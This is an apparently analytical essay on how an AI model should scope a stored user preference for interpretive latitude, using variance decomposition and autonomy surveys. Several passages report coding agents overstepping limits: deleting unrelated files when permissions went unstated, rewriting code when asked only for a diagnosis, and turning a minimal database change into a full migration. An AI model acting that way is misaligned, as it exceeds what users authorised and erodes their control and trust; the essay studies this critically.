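# Does preferred interpretive latitude belong to the user or to the user and the task together?

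## Interpretive latitude and the settings that store it

Instructions in ordinary language leave things out, so on every request an AI assistant has to decide how closely to follow the words and how much to add, drop or change to give the user what they seem to want. People differ in how much of this they welcome, and the same person may welcome it in one kind of work and resent it in another. Many assistants now keep notes on users' preferences between conversations, so somebody has to decide which tasks a note about this preference applies to.

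Suppose a developer at an online shop makes two requests on the same afternoon. First she asks a coding assistant to raise the timeout from ten seconds to thirty in the payment function, which is in production and handling real customers' payments. A literal response would change only that number, while a free one would also rewrite the error handling around it, rename two confusing variables and update the library that connects to the bank. The extra changes may be improvements, but she wants only the number changed because she has to check every changed line before it goes live, other code depends on how the function behaves now, and a mistake would affect customers before she noticed it.

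An hour later she asks the same assistant for ten one-word names for a budgeting app. A literal response lists ten single words, most of them related to coins. A free response offers seven single words and three two-word names, and adds that a name about calm or sleep might stand out among rivals named after money. Here she wants the free response, because she had run out of ideas, her one-word rule was a first guess at what would sound good, and she can skip a bad name in a second.

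*Interpretive latitude* is how far an assistant may depart from the literal wording of a request in order to do what it thinks the user wants. The low end is *literal execution*, which means following the wording exactly and doing nothing more.

Developers of AI models already set a general level of latitude for their products. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic's Claude models should behave, says Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several words, so giving only one would be too literal. A user who asks for better flow in an essay probably does not want new content, so substantive edits would be too liberal. While fixing one bug, Claude should point out other bugs it notices but not necessarily fix them. The bug example is the most useful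 because it separates telling the user about a problem from acting on it. Our developer might be glad to hear that her error handling is weak but annoyed to find it rewritten. All three examples rely on guesses about a typical user, which a stored preference is meant to improve on for a particular user.

Production code may not always call for literal execution. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a checkout that keeps timing out. The user asks an agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step work with software tools) to add a module that retries the payment. An agent that does exactly this will charge people twice, because the request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the response was lost. The user did not know this when writing the instruction. In 100 real coding sessions that Liu and colleagues examined,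 56% of opening instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary, and an agent could have inferred about half of the useful later additions from the project itself.

They also compared two prompts on a benchmark of 64 tasks with five requirements each. One told models to treat the instruction as the complete specification, and the other told them to treat it as evidence of what the task needed. With the evidence prompt, eight leading models met between 15.7 and 34.1 percentage points more of the requirements on their first submission. The benchmark puts literal execution at a disadvantage by design, since no opening instruction covered more than two of the five requirements. But the results do show that a user who prefers literal execution can be worse off for it, so studies need to measure what users prefer separately from what serves them best.

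### Permission, clarification and style

Permission concerns which actions an assistant may take, while latitude concerns how it reads the request. An assistant may have permission to edit every file in a project when its user wants only one number changed. The product names call for a lot of latitude but no permissions, because the assistant only has to write text. The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's document, covers the two under separate headings, one on the letter and spirit of instructions and the other on an agreed "scope of autonomy". That scope defines which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must pause for approval. The assistant must stay within it even if going outside seems to be in the user's interest.

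In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless tasks and counted actions that nobody had authorised, such as deleting unrelated files. Anthropic's Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was allowed to touch. When the researchers removed only that statement, the rate of overstepping rose to 17.1%. They class this as a problem of authorisation rather than capability.

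An agent that reads a prompt loosely often does something the user didn't authorise. For example, a developer asks "Why is this slow?" and the agent rewrites the function. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) treats this as a mistake about what kind of sentence the user wrote, because the developer asked for a diagnosis and has yet to decide whether it is right and the fix is worth making. "Could you add the retry logic?" is a polite request for edits, while "How would you add the retry logic?" is a question about method that doesn't call for any.

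Asking clarifying questions is a way to handle uncertainty, and an agent can do it at any level of latitude. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer who wanted pagination, with separate pages to click through, and got a list that loads more items as the reader scrolls. Both fit the request, so telling the agent to be more literal would not have helped. It needed to ask or state its assumption. When intent is unclear, OpenAI's document similarly recommends that the model make a safe guess if there is one, say what it assumes, and ask where appropriate, with more caution when a misunderstanding would be hard to undo.

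Developers also seem to see an agent misunderstanding a task and an agent doing too much as separate problems. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers who use coding agents why they step in while an agent is working and when they want it to check in. Those who step in because the agent misunderstood the task were more likely than others to want a pause when instructions are ambiguous (66% against 40%). Those who step in because the agent changed more than they requested were more likely to want a pause when it departs from the original plan (59% against 34%). These findings are correlations in self-reports.

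Style (tone, length and formatting) is the easiest of the three to set apart, because an assistant can be curt or chatty however freely it interprets a request. The two still get confused because a long answer looks like an ambitious one. A user who complains "too much" may be objecting to three paragraphs of explanation or to three unrequested changes. An assistant that stores the complaint as "keep it short" may keep making the changes and just explain them less.

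### Autonomy, the nearest thing that studies measure

Few researchers ask people how freely they want an assistant to interpret their wording. Most ask how much autonomy or automation people will accept, usually on a scale of levels. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and names five levels after the user's role in each. The paper illustrates all five with the same request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

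| User's role | Division of work | What happens to the request |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on demand | The user does the research while the agent suggests search queries and summarises reports |
| Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any point | The agent drafts a plan; the user edits it and keeps the data analysis |
| Consultant | The agent plans and works; the user gives direction and feedback | The agent asks which areas of the literature to explore further |
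| Approver | The agent turns to the user only for blockers and consequential steps | The agent asks for login details and for a yes or no on the report's format |
| Observer | The agent does everything; the user can watch or switch it off | The agent delivers a finished report |

Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, use an older kind of scale from automation research that orders levels by who decides and who acts. At the lowest level, the AI has no role. At the next levels, it makes suggestions, acts subject to the developer's sign-off, acts unless the developer vetoes, and finally decides and acts with minimal human involvement. The researchers asked 448 Microsoft developers open-ended questions about where they did and did not want AI in their work, and sorted the answers onto this scale. Wu and colleagues at first used the five roles from the table, but pilot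 participants found the options slow and difficult to interpret, so the final survey used a plain five-point scale from close supervision to independent work.

Autonomy and latitude partly overlap, because an agent that works unattended has to fill any gaps in its instructions itself. But an agent that runs all night without supervision and converts four thousand files exactly as instructed has high autonomy and almost no latitude. An autocomplete tool that turns half a line into a whole function, then waits for the user to accept it, has little autonomy but plenty of latitude at the operator level. Similarly, a survey respondent who rates testing as "independent work" has said that they don't want to watch it, but not whether they would welcome tests they never asked for. Later sections rely heavily on surveys of autonomy and note where this difference affects a conclusion.

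### What a stored preference should apply to

Suppose the developer says they are pleased with the product names, and the assistant records "this user likes initiative". The range of requests that a stored setting governs is its *scope*. Which later requests this record should apply to depends on what the preference belongs to, and there are four candidates.

- **The person.** She likes initiative in general, and one stored value, a *per-user setting*, should govern everything she asks for.
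- **The task.** Nearly everyone wants freedom in brainstorming and restraint in production code, so the assistant needs a *task default*, the same for all users, and her praise reveals little about her in particular.
- **The user-task pair.** She has her own level for naming products and her own level for payment code, and nobody could work out either from her general habits and the usual habits of people doing that task.
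- **The occasion.** She had time to browse that afternoon, and with a deadline an hour away she would have wanted ten one-word names.

Storing a preference for interpretive latitude at the wrong level causes different errors depending on the level. If a user likes latitude only when brainstorming but the assistant records this as a general preference, it adds unrequested error handling to her next change to payment code. This is *spillover*, applying a preference learned in one context to another where it does not hold. If the assistant ties the preference to the task alone, a colleague who wanted exactly ten one-word names gets an essay on branding. If it ties the preference to each user-task pair but the user likes initiative everywhere, she has to teach it the same preference again for slides, emails and database queries. An assistant that mistakes a passing mood for a lasting preference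 will keep acting on it for months.

Tang and colleagues studied 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly pushed back against the agent. The agent had misread the developer's intent in 26.95% of the episodes, gone beyond the request in 10.20%, and broken an explicit constraint in 38.33%, though an episode could fall into more than one category. In one case, a developer asked for a minimal database change to allow empty values in one column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration. In 90.50% of the episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust, and the system was not damaged. Tang and colleagues did not code wrongly applied stored preferences as a cause, so these figures measure how common the symptoms are, but not how many of them better scoping would prevent.

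Large changes should not always count as overreach. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why? (2026)* compared agents' code changes with human developers' changes for the same problems. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers, but most of the extra edits were to tests. Outside test files, the ratio was 1.09, and the tasks needed most of the code that the agents wrote.

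Spillover has been easier to demonstrate with preferences about style. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave models a memory file on each of ten invented users, including tastes such as a humorous tone or emojis, and had them write to recipients like a bank loan officer or a tax agent. GPT-5.2, the most selective of the leading models they tested, applied 40.95% of the preferences it should have held back, and Gemini 3 Pro applied 86.48%. All the models could recall every preference when asked, so the errors did not come from faulty recall. Adding an instruction to use only the preferences that suited the task cut the rates to 21.52% for GPT-5.2 and 12.80% for Gemini 3 Pro. This suggests that a record with too wide a scope does less harm when the assistant checks it against the request.

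The same check is less certain to work for latitude. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) frames the problem as a choice between applying and suppressing each stored preference, given the recipient, task or query. That suits a preference about emojis, which a letter either contains or does not. Latitude comes in degrees, so an assistant that correctly decides to apply "this user likes initiative" to a request must still decide how much initiative to take. Mistakes are also harder to spot. A joke in a loan application is obvious, while an unrequested change to a payment function may go unnoticed until a customer complains.

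## Four sources of variation in how much latitude a user wants

The person, the task, the pair and the occasion can all affect how much latitude a user wants on a single request. Put that latitude on a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 is literal execution and 10 leaves the assistant free to treat the wording as a rough hint. The number is then a sum:

*latitude wanted = overall mean + person effect + task effect + user-by-task interaction + occasion effect*

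The overall mean is the average over all users and all kinds of task. The other four terms are deviations, which can be positive or negative.

- **Person effect.** How far this user's average across tasks lies above or below the overall mean.
- **Task effect.** How far the average for this kind of task, across users, lies above or below the overall mean.
- **User-by-task interaction.** What remains of this user's lasting preference for this kind of task after subtracting the overall mean, the person effect and the task effect.
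- **Occasion effect.** What the moment adds or takes away, such as a deadline or a bad mood.

Suppose the overall mean latitude is 6, a user named Ana has a person effect of −1, and production fixes have a task effect of −3. If Ana has no preference specific to production fixes beyond these two effects, she normally wants a latitude of 2 for them. If an outage lowers this by another point, she wants 1.

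Each way of storing a preference includes only some of these terms. A task default is the overall mean plus the task effect. A user offset is the person effect alone, which the assistant adds to whichever default applies. An absolute per-user setting is the overall mean plus the person effect. A separate value for each user-task pair includes every term except the occasion effect.

Film recommenders start from the same sum. In Althoff's (2021) course slides on Netflix's contest to improve its recommendations, the mean rating is 3.7 stars, *The Sixth Sense* scores 0.5 above the mean, and a viewer named Joe rates 0.2 below it. The first guess for Joe's rating of the film is therefore 4 stars. If Joe loves ghost stories, that guess will be too low because of an interaction between viewer and film that can't be seen in either one's average.

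### The same model in exams and courtrooms

The sum comes from generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s and set out in a 1972 book. This branch of the statistics of testing studies how well a score from one set of questions and examiners would hold for others. In *Generalizability Theory*, a guide for language exam designers, Verhelst (2004) writes a person's score on a test item as the sum of a general effect, a person effect, an item effect, an interaction and measurement error. Able students have high person effects, and easy items have high item effects. The interaction covers cases like John, who is especially good on items 1 and 2, and Mary, who does especially badly on item 3 but well on item 17. For latitude, kinds of task replace the items. If the effects are independent, their variances (average squared deviations) add up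 to the total variance, so researchers can report the share that comes from each.

*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) uses parallel terms for disagreement among professionals such as judges and doctors. *Level noise* is a consistent difference between judges, as when one is harsher on average than another. *Pattern noise* is a difference in how they respond to particular cases. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos et al., 2024) repeats the book's example of a judge who is harsher than average but relatively lenient toward white-collar criminals. *Occasion noise* comes from passing factors like fatigue and counts as part of pattern noise. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024) gives the book's formula, in which the square of total noise equals the sum of the squares of level noise and pattern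 noise.

| Latitude | Generalizability theory | *Noise* |
|---|---|---|
| Person effect | Person effect | Level noise |
| Task effect | Item or task effect | None, since different cases deserve different verdicts |
| User-by-task interaction | Person-by-item interaction | The lasting part of pattern noise |
| Occasion effect | Occasion effects, or measurement error | Occasion noise, the passing part of pattern noise |

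In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Sibony gives the example of performance reviews. He says that only about a quarter of a rating reflects the employee's performance and the rest is noise. Some raters are more generous than others, some are in a better mood that day, and some respond in their own way to a particular colleague.

The book's arithmetic carries over to latitude more easily than its advice. *The outrage heuristic* (Sunstein, 2024) defines noise as "unjustified variability in judgments". A defendant's sentence, for example, should not depend on which judge hears the case. But two users who want different latitude are not disagreeing about the answer to one question. Each knows what they want, and an assistant should respect the difference rather than average it away. Even an occasion effect can be justified, since a user with a deadline has a good reason to want exactly ten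 names and no commentary.

### When one user always wants a little more

Ana and another user, Ben, each use an assistant for production fixes, brainstorming and email. In what follows, the *parallel case* is the one in which they want these levels of latitude:

| | Production fix | Brainstorm | Email | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Ben | 4 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Average | 3 | 9 | 6 | 6 |

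The score for a way of storing preferences is its mean squared error, which is the average across the six cells of the squared gap between the stored level and the wanted level. Squaring makes one miss of four points as bad as four misses of two points, which suits a setting where small misjudgments are easy to ignore.

If the assistant stores a single global value, the best choice is 6. This differs from Ana's levels by 4, 2 and 1 and from Ben's by 2, 4 and 1. The squares of these differences add up to 42, so the mean squared error across the six levels is 7.

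If each user instead has an absolute value, 5 for Ana and 7 for Ben, both values are right for email but three points too high for production fixes and three points too low for brainstorming. The error is still 6. On production fixes, Ana would be better off with a sensible task default of 3 and no personalisation, because the default misses her level by one point and her own setting misses it by three.

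Task defaults of 3, 9 and 6 are off by one point in every cell, for an error of 1. Adding an offset of −1 for Ana and +1 for Ben reduces the error to 0. Ben wants two points more latitude than Ana on every task, so the assistant needs only one number for each user in addition to the task defaults.

### When users compare tasks differently

In the *crossed case*, Ana wants what she wanted before. Ben's average is still 7, but he now wants more latitude for email than for brainstorming:

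| | Production fix | Brainstorm | Email | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Ben | 6 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Average | 4 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

Perhaps Ben hates writing email and is happy to let the assistant take it over, but uses brainstorming sessions to fill in a fixed template. The error is now 5 with the global value of 6, 4 with absolute values of 5 and 7, and 3 with task defaults of 4, 7 and 7.

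Adding the offsets gives Ana 3, 6 and 6 and Ben 5, 8 and 8. Ana gets one point too much on production fixes and email and two points too little on brainstorming, and Ben's errors are the opposite, so the error is 2. No other defaults and offsets give a smaller error. Any such scheme keeps the same distance between Ana and Ben on every task, but Ben wants four points more than Ana on production fixes and email and two points less on brainstorming. Only a separate value for each user-task pair reduces the error to 0.

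| What the assistant stores | Values stored | Error, parallel case | Error, crossed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One global value | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| One absolute value per user | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Task defaults | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Task defaults plus a user offset | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| One value per user-task pair | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The drops in error equal the variances of the separate effects. In the parallel case, the total of 7 consists of 1 for the person, 6 for the task and 0 for the interaction. In the crossed case, the total of 5 consists of 1 for the person, 2 for the task and 2 for the interaction. Task defaults therefore leave an error of 3, of which 1 is level noise squared and 2 is pattern noise squared, in the terms of *Noise*.

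With two users and three tasks, storing a value for every user-task pair takes only one more value than storing a default for each user and an offset for each task. With a thousand users and twenty tasks, it takes 20,000 values instead of 1,020, and somebody has to supply or infer each one. These tables are invented, so they show which patterns are possible but not which are common. A later section covers the shares that surveys have measured.

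### Absolute settings and user offsets

Ana wants a latitude of 2 for production fixes and 8 for brainstorming. No single level suits both tasks, which is a reason to reject an absolute per-user setting, but not a per-user offset. In the parallel case, where people differ by the same amount on every task, an offset of −1 from each task's baseline gives Ana the right latitude on both. Storing a value for each user-task pair is necessary only if there is an interaction, where people differ in how tasks compare.

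Ana's three levels are the same in both cases, so even an assistant that knew them exactly couldn't tell from them alone whether one offset would have been enough. That depends on how her levels compare with other people's. If thousands of other users shared her pattern, the task defaults would end up close to her levels, and only people like Ben would need their own values for particular tasks.

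Arguments for personalised AI often skip this comparison. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) observes that someone may prefer directness in one context and circumspection in another, and concludes that any single aggregated signal is "ill-suited to the diversity of tasks". This is true of a signal that sets one level for every task, but it doesn't necessarily hold for one that adjusts each task's default up or down, since most people may agree on which contexts call for directness and which for circumspection.

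*CUPID* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether models can infer a user's preferences from earlier conversations, attaches preferences directly to pairs of user and context. It defines a contextual preference as one a user holds when a particular person, place, tool or activity is involved. That definition fits preferences peculiar to one user in one context, but by itself it doesn't show how much of such a preference other users share.

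*Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, separates topical preferences, such as interests and opinions, from behavioural ones, such as tone and general interaction tendencies, and describes the behavioural ones as often stable across tasks. Latitude seems closer to the behavioural kind. But "stable" could mean that a user wants the same level of latitude in every task, or that their level stays the same distance from the average user's. In the parallel case, Ben's level ranges from 4 to 10 while his distance from the average never changes.

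Generalizability theory makes a similar distinction. Rast and Clayson (2026) explain in *Enhancing generalizability theory with mixed‐effects models for heteroscedasticity in psychological measurement* that differences in difficulty between tasks don't affect decisions about how people rank, because a hard task lowers everyone's score. They do affect absolute decisions, such as whether a candidate has reached a fixed pass mark. A user offset is like a rank because it records where Ana stands relative to others. Differences between tasks therefore don't change it, but they do make an absolute setting inaccurate.

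The distinction also matters when an assistant learns from past requests. Suppose Ana has used it for nine brainstorms and one production fix. Her average latitude is 7.4, well above the overall mean of 6, so an assistant that averages her requests will record that she likes a lot of initiative. But in the parallel case, she wants one point less than the default on both tasks. To detect this, the assistant has to subtract the task default from each observation before averaging. A note such as "likes initiative" loses this information because it omits the baseline.

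Ratings can also create a person effect where there is none, if people read the scale differently. In the research Sunstein describes, people largely agreed when they rated personal injury cases for outrage on a scale from 0 to 6. But when they had to set damages in dollars, a group that rated a case 4 might award $500,000, $2 million or $10 million, because people had no common idea of what points on the dollar scale meant. Agreement improves when a scale has an upper limit and describes some of its points. Similarly, Ben's extra two points might only mean that he calls "9" what Ana calls "7". If he also likes to use the ends of the scale, the difference will look like an interaction. Researchers can reduce both problems by describing what the assistant would do at several levels, or by showing people finished responses and asking which they would rather have received.

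### Why researchers need more than one rating per task

Suppose the crossed table came from a survey that asked Ana and Ben about each task once. Ben answered 6 for production fixes, 6 for brainstorming and 9 for email. Two explanations could produce the same table. These may be his lasting preferences, or he may normally want 4, 10 and 7, as in the parallel case, but his circumstances that day added two points to production fixes, took four off brainstorming and added two to email. He might have been too tired to spell out the fix or the email, and have had a client waiting for names in a set format.

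Verhelst shows why no analysis of that table can separate the interaction between person and item from the error in a single answer. Both are specific to one person and one item, and each cell holds only one number that combines them. Researchers can therefore estimate only their combined variance, a problem statisticians call *confounding*.

If Ben's lasting preferences are 4, 10 and 7 but an assistant that stores pairs records his answers from that day, it will be four points too literal every time he brainstorms. Its error over all six cells is 4. Task defaults and offsets calculated from the same answers have an error of only 2, because averaging reduces the effect of the unusual day. Storing pairs is therefore the best choice for the crossed table only if the table reflects lasting preferences.

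Asking again on another day can help distinguish the explanations. If Ben gives 6, 6 and 9 a month later, the pattern is probably his own. If he gives 4, 10 and 7, the first pattern probably came from the day. Suppose he gives 5, 8 and 8, while Ana repeats her earlier answers. Ben's answers differed from the predictions of defaults plus offsets by +1, −2 and +1 in the first round, and by +0.5, −1 and +0.5 in the second. Multiplying the two differences for each task and averaging the products gives 1, and Ana's answers give the same result. This estimates the lasting interaction, because the products of accidental differences on separate days tend to cancel out when averaged. The first round alone would have given an estimate of 2. Real estimates need far more than two people, and a later section covers how many observations it takes to learn one user-task pair.

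Researchers have previously confused variation between tasks with variation between occasions. In 1993, a team studying hands-on science tests reported that students' results depended heavily on which tasks they got, and suggested using more tasks or grouping similar tasks before choosing among them. Cronbach and others later pointed out that students usually did each task only once. The team re-examined its data in *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments* (1999) and found that the variation came both from students being better at certain tasks and from their results on a task changing between occasions. Sorting tasks into finer groups doesn't reduce the variation between occasions, so splitting "coding" into twelve subcategories won't help an assistant whose user's preferred latitude mostly varies from day to day.

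Political surveys show how large the temporary part of the variation can be. *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy and Instability* (Lauderdale, Vivyan and Hanretty, 2018) used repeated answers from US citizens on prominent issues. Position on a single ideological scale accounted for about one seventh of the variation, individuals' lasting views on particular issues for about three sevenths, and unstable answers for the remaining three sevenths. With only one answer per issue, the study could not have separated the last two, and six sevenths of the variation might have been mistaken for personal conviction. Political views differ greatly from preferences about coding assistants, so the proportions may not carry over.

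Repeated scores help distinguish a lasting weakness from a bad day only if they come from separate performances. Verhelst imagines a music contest in which each student plays each piece once in front of a whole jury. If John plays Brahms badly that day, every juror will mark him down, and because they agree, the weakness will look lasting. The first round of PISA, an international study of school students, had this design. Four raters scored the same written answers to reading questions, and the student-by-item interaction accounted for 50% to 61% of the variance in five countries. Some of that interaction may likewise be slips that students would not have repeated. Three annotators who read the same conversation and agree on how much latitude the user wanted have also measured only one occasion.

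Adding people or factors doesn't solve the problem either. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) crosses five factors, including the person, the model and the prompt template, and estimates 31 effects. But it has only one observation per combination, so it can't separate the highest-order interaction from error.

Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, calls a related difficulty "the problem of one". If a test has a single essay question, researchers can't tell a good writer from someone who happens to suit that question. Larger samples don't help, and neither does averaging many studies that each use one question. In the crossed case, Ben would score four points above Ana in a study of production fixes alone, but two points below her in a study of brainstorming alone. The variance between them is 4 for production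 fixes, 1 for brainstorming and 4 for email. The average is 3, of which 1 is the person effect and 2 is the interaction. So large differences between users in a survey about one kind of task don't show that those users differ in general.

Brennan's remedy is a side study, possibly smaller than the main one, in which the same people answer at least two questions. To do the same for occasions, researchers could survey several thousand users once and a few hundred of them again some weeks later. The gap between surveys matters because a bad mood that lowers all of a user's answers in one sitting looks just like a low person effect. With several occasions, researchers can also separate day-to-day changes that affect a user's answers on all tasks from those that affect only one kind of task. The model combines both in its single term for occasion.

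An assistant's records contain many requests from the same user, but these aren't necessarily the repeats that surveys lack, because two production fixes can differ in content as well as timing. If Ana wants a literal reading for a payment function and a freer one for a log message, an assistant that files both under "production fix" will mistake a difference between tasks for a change of mood. Users may also be steadier about some tasks than others. The usual model assumes the same amount of leftover variation everywhere, and Rast and Clayson extend it so that the amount can differ by task and by person. Ana might want 2 on nearly every production fix but anything from 5 to 10 when brainstorming, and a single figure for her consistency would hide that difference.

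### Could one rule per user cover every task?

Someone might object that whether the preference belongs to the user or to the user and the task together is only a matter of wording. Any table of user-task pairs can become a list of rules, one for each user. Ben's row in the crossed case becomes "6 for production fixes, 6 for brainstorming and 9 for email", and this rule belongs to Ben alone.

The rewriting always works, but the assistant would still have to learn each entry in Ben's rule separately, or Ben would have to set it. His rule has three entries because his row has three cells, and with twenty kinds of task it would have twenty. The complexity of a user's rule is what matters in practice. In the parallel case, the rule needs one number however many tasks there are, provided that the assistant has the task defaults.

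Some rules are longer than a single offset but shorter than a full set of stored pairs. Suppose a third user, Cara, wants 5 for production fixes, 7 for brainstorming and 6 for email, where the defaults are 3, 9 and 6. An offset can't produce these levels, because Cara is above the default on one task and below it on another. But each of Cara's levels is a third as far from 6 as the default is, in the same direction. A rule with two numbers, an offset of zero and a multiplier of one third, gives all three levels exactly, and it would still need only two numbers for a hundred tasks. Cara's levels therefore contain an interaction between user and task that can be stored without listing every pair.

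Recommender systems extend this idea. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) describes films by a few factors, such as how serious or escapist they are, and each viewer by how much they like films that score high on each factor. A system can then predict a viewer's rating of a film they haven't seen without storing a value for every viewer and film. The factors for latitude might be how hard a mistake is to undo and how much the user cares about the exact wording. More factors can capture more of the differences between people, as when Lauderdale and colleagues added a second ideological dimension and the share of opinion that ideology explained doubled on average. But each added factor is another number to learn for every user, and with enough factors, describing a user takes as many numbers as storing a separate value for each task.

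We can test whether a rule is really shorter than the table by applying it to a new kind of request. If Ben's rule is "literal when mistakes are hard to undo, free otherwise", the assistant can apply it the first time he asks for a database migration. A list of his levels for production fixes, brainstorming and email doesn't cover migrations, even if somebody calls the list a rule. If nearly everyone follows the same rule, it belongs in the task defaults, and the assistant needs to store only how Ben departs from it.

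## How much variation surveys attribute to people and to tasks

Several surveys show roughly how much variation comes from people and how much from tasks, though nearly all of them measure autonomy rather than latitude. In most of them, the kind of task accounts for only a few percent of the variation. Where researchers measured the share due to the person, it was much larger. People and tasks together usually leave a lot of variation unexplained, which could reflect lasting preferences about particular tasks or be mostly noise.

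### How to read a share of variance

Researchers often report an *intraclass correlation*, the share of variance that lies between groups of ratings. Its meaning depends on how they group the ratings. In the crossed case, grouping by user gives an intraclass correlation of 1/5, or 0.20, because the person effect supplies 1 of the total variance of 5. Grouping by task gives 2/5, or 0.40, and puts the remaining 60% into one leftover term. A third of that term comes from Ben wanting more latitude than Ana in general and two thirds from the interaction, but the researcher can't separate the two.

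Other models combine measured predictors, such as type of work or years of experience, with an adjustment for each participant that raises or lowers all their predicted ratings. Researchers usually report both the *marginal R²*, which is the share of variance that the measured predictors explain, and the *conditional R²*, which is the share that the predictors and adjustments explain together. The gap between them is the share due to consistent differences between people that the predictors don't explain.

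In the crossed case, a model with the task as its only predictor would have a marginal R² of 0.40 and a conditional R² of 0.60. The remaining 0.40 would be the interaction and any error. If participants answer everything in one sitting, the "consistent" differences between them can include the effects of passing moods.

### Developers differ more than their types of work

The clearest figures come from Choudhuri and colleagues, who coded Microsoft developers' answers by level of autonomy. Each developer covered two or three of five types of work, which gave 1,535 coded responses, about 3.4 per developer. In the median response, AI could do the work but needed the developer's approval before the work took effect. In 26% of responses, AI could act without approval.

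The type of work made a clear difference to how much autonomy developers would accept. An odds ratio below 1 in this table means that developers were less likely to accept higher autonomy for that type of work than for development.

| Type of work | Examples | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Quality and risk | Testing, code review, security | 1.67 |
| Development | Coding, bug fixing, refactoring | 1 (baseline) |
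| Infrastructure and operations | Deployment, monitoring, customer support | 0.79 |
| Design and planning | System design, requirements | 0.42 |
| Meta-work | Mentoring, communication, documentation | 0.33 |

All of these except infrastructure and operations differ reliably from development. But the model's measured predictors together explain only about 7% of the variance (marginal R² = 0.07). These predictors are the type of work, four ratings of each task, and the developers' experience, risk tolerance and enthusiasm for technology. The conditional R² is 0.49, so consistent differences between developers that the predictors didn't capture account for about 42% of the variance, six times as much as the predictors do.

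The odds ratios and the R² figures are easier to reconcile on a common scale. The odds of accepting higher autonomy are about five times as high for quality and risk as for meta-work. If the model has the usual residual variance for its type, the 0.42 gap between the R² figures implies that the odds are also about five times as high for a developer one standard deviation more permissive than average. Switching from mentoring to testing therefore changes the expected answer about as much as replacing an average developer with one who is more permissive than five in six of their colleagues.

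The person share may be too high because of how the researchers obtained the levels. One developer wrote that AI could take over code review, that testing was the same, and that "Both would require mandatory human post-review". Under the coding rules, an answer like this is split into one response per task, and its last sentence pushes both responses towards the same level. Writing habits can have a similar effect. An answer that describes AI acting but mentions neither approval nor a veto is placed between the third and fourth levels. A developer who never thinks to mention approval will therefore tend to score higher on every task than one who always does, even if they want the same thing. Two researchers and a panel of three AI models agreed closely on the levels, but they all read the same sentences, so their agreement doesn't solve this problem.

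The task share may be too low because the model divides work into only five broad types. For example, within meta-work, developers often kept mentoring entirely for themselves but were fairly comfortable with AI writing documentation. The model has no term for differences between tasks of the same type, so most of this variation falls in the 51% it leaves unexplained. That 51% also contains most of any interaction between developer and type of work.

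The share of variance attributed to people also depends on how varied the tasks are. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026), 56 people at an Italian university judged an AI system's answers to seven questions about short videos. After each answer, they said whether they would reject the system's help on a similar task, use it but check the result, or delegate fully. The variance between participants was 19.08, on a scale where the leftover variance is normally about 3.3, so about 85% of the variance was between people after allowing for predictors such as trust in the system.

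The 85% is twice the share among the Microsoft developers, but the two figures aren't comparable because all seven trials were the same kind of task. The 85% therefore includes any interaction between the person and that kind of task, which is Brennan's "problem of one".

In *Ready for What?* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2026), 982 participants rated how prepared communities were for 17 AI and robotics challenges, and 32.5% of the variance in ratings was between people. The ratings did not cover what anyone wanted from an assistant.

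### Workers disagree about the same task

The largest survey of this kind covers many more tasks but does not estimate how much of the variation comes from differences between people. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations to rate tasks from their own jobs, 844 in all, by how much they would want an AI system to do each one for them completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). The average rating was above the midpoint for 46.1% of the tasks.

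In an appendix, Shao and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in these ratings came from the tasks. Their model controls for workers' characteristics, such as age, income, experience and attitudes to AI, and splits the remaining variance into 0.066 between tasks and 1.254 left over. The intraclass correlation is 0.066/1.320, or 0.05, so only about 5% of the variation remaining after those controls lies between tasks.

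The model has no adjustment for each worker, so the other 95% combines general differences between workers that their measured characteristics missed, lasting preferences about particular tasks, passing circumstances and error. Any of these could be the largest, so the 95% shouldn't all be credited to the workers. Workers rated about four tasks each, so adding a worker adjustment could separate out some of the variation due to the worker. The interaction between worker and task would still be mixed with error because no worker rated the same task twice.

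The measured characteristics suggest that people differ in general. Workers who strongly agreed that AI relieves people of tedious work wanted about 0.69 points more automation than those who gave the reference answer, while the standard deviation between tasks was only 0.26 points. These differences between workers aren't part of the 95% either, because the model removes them before dividing up the remaining variation.

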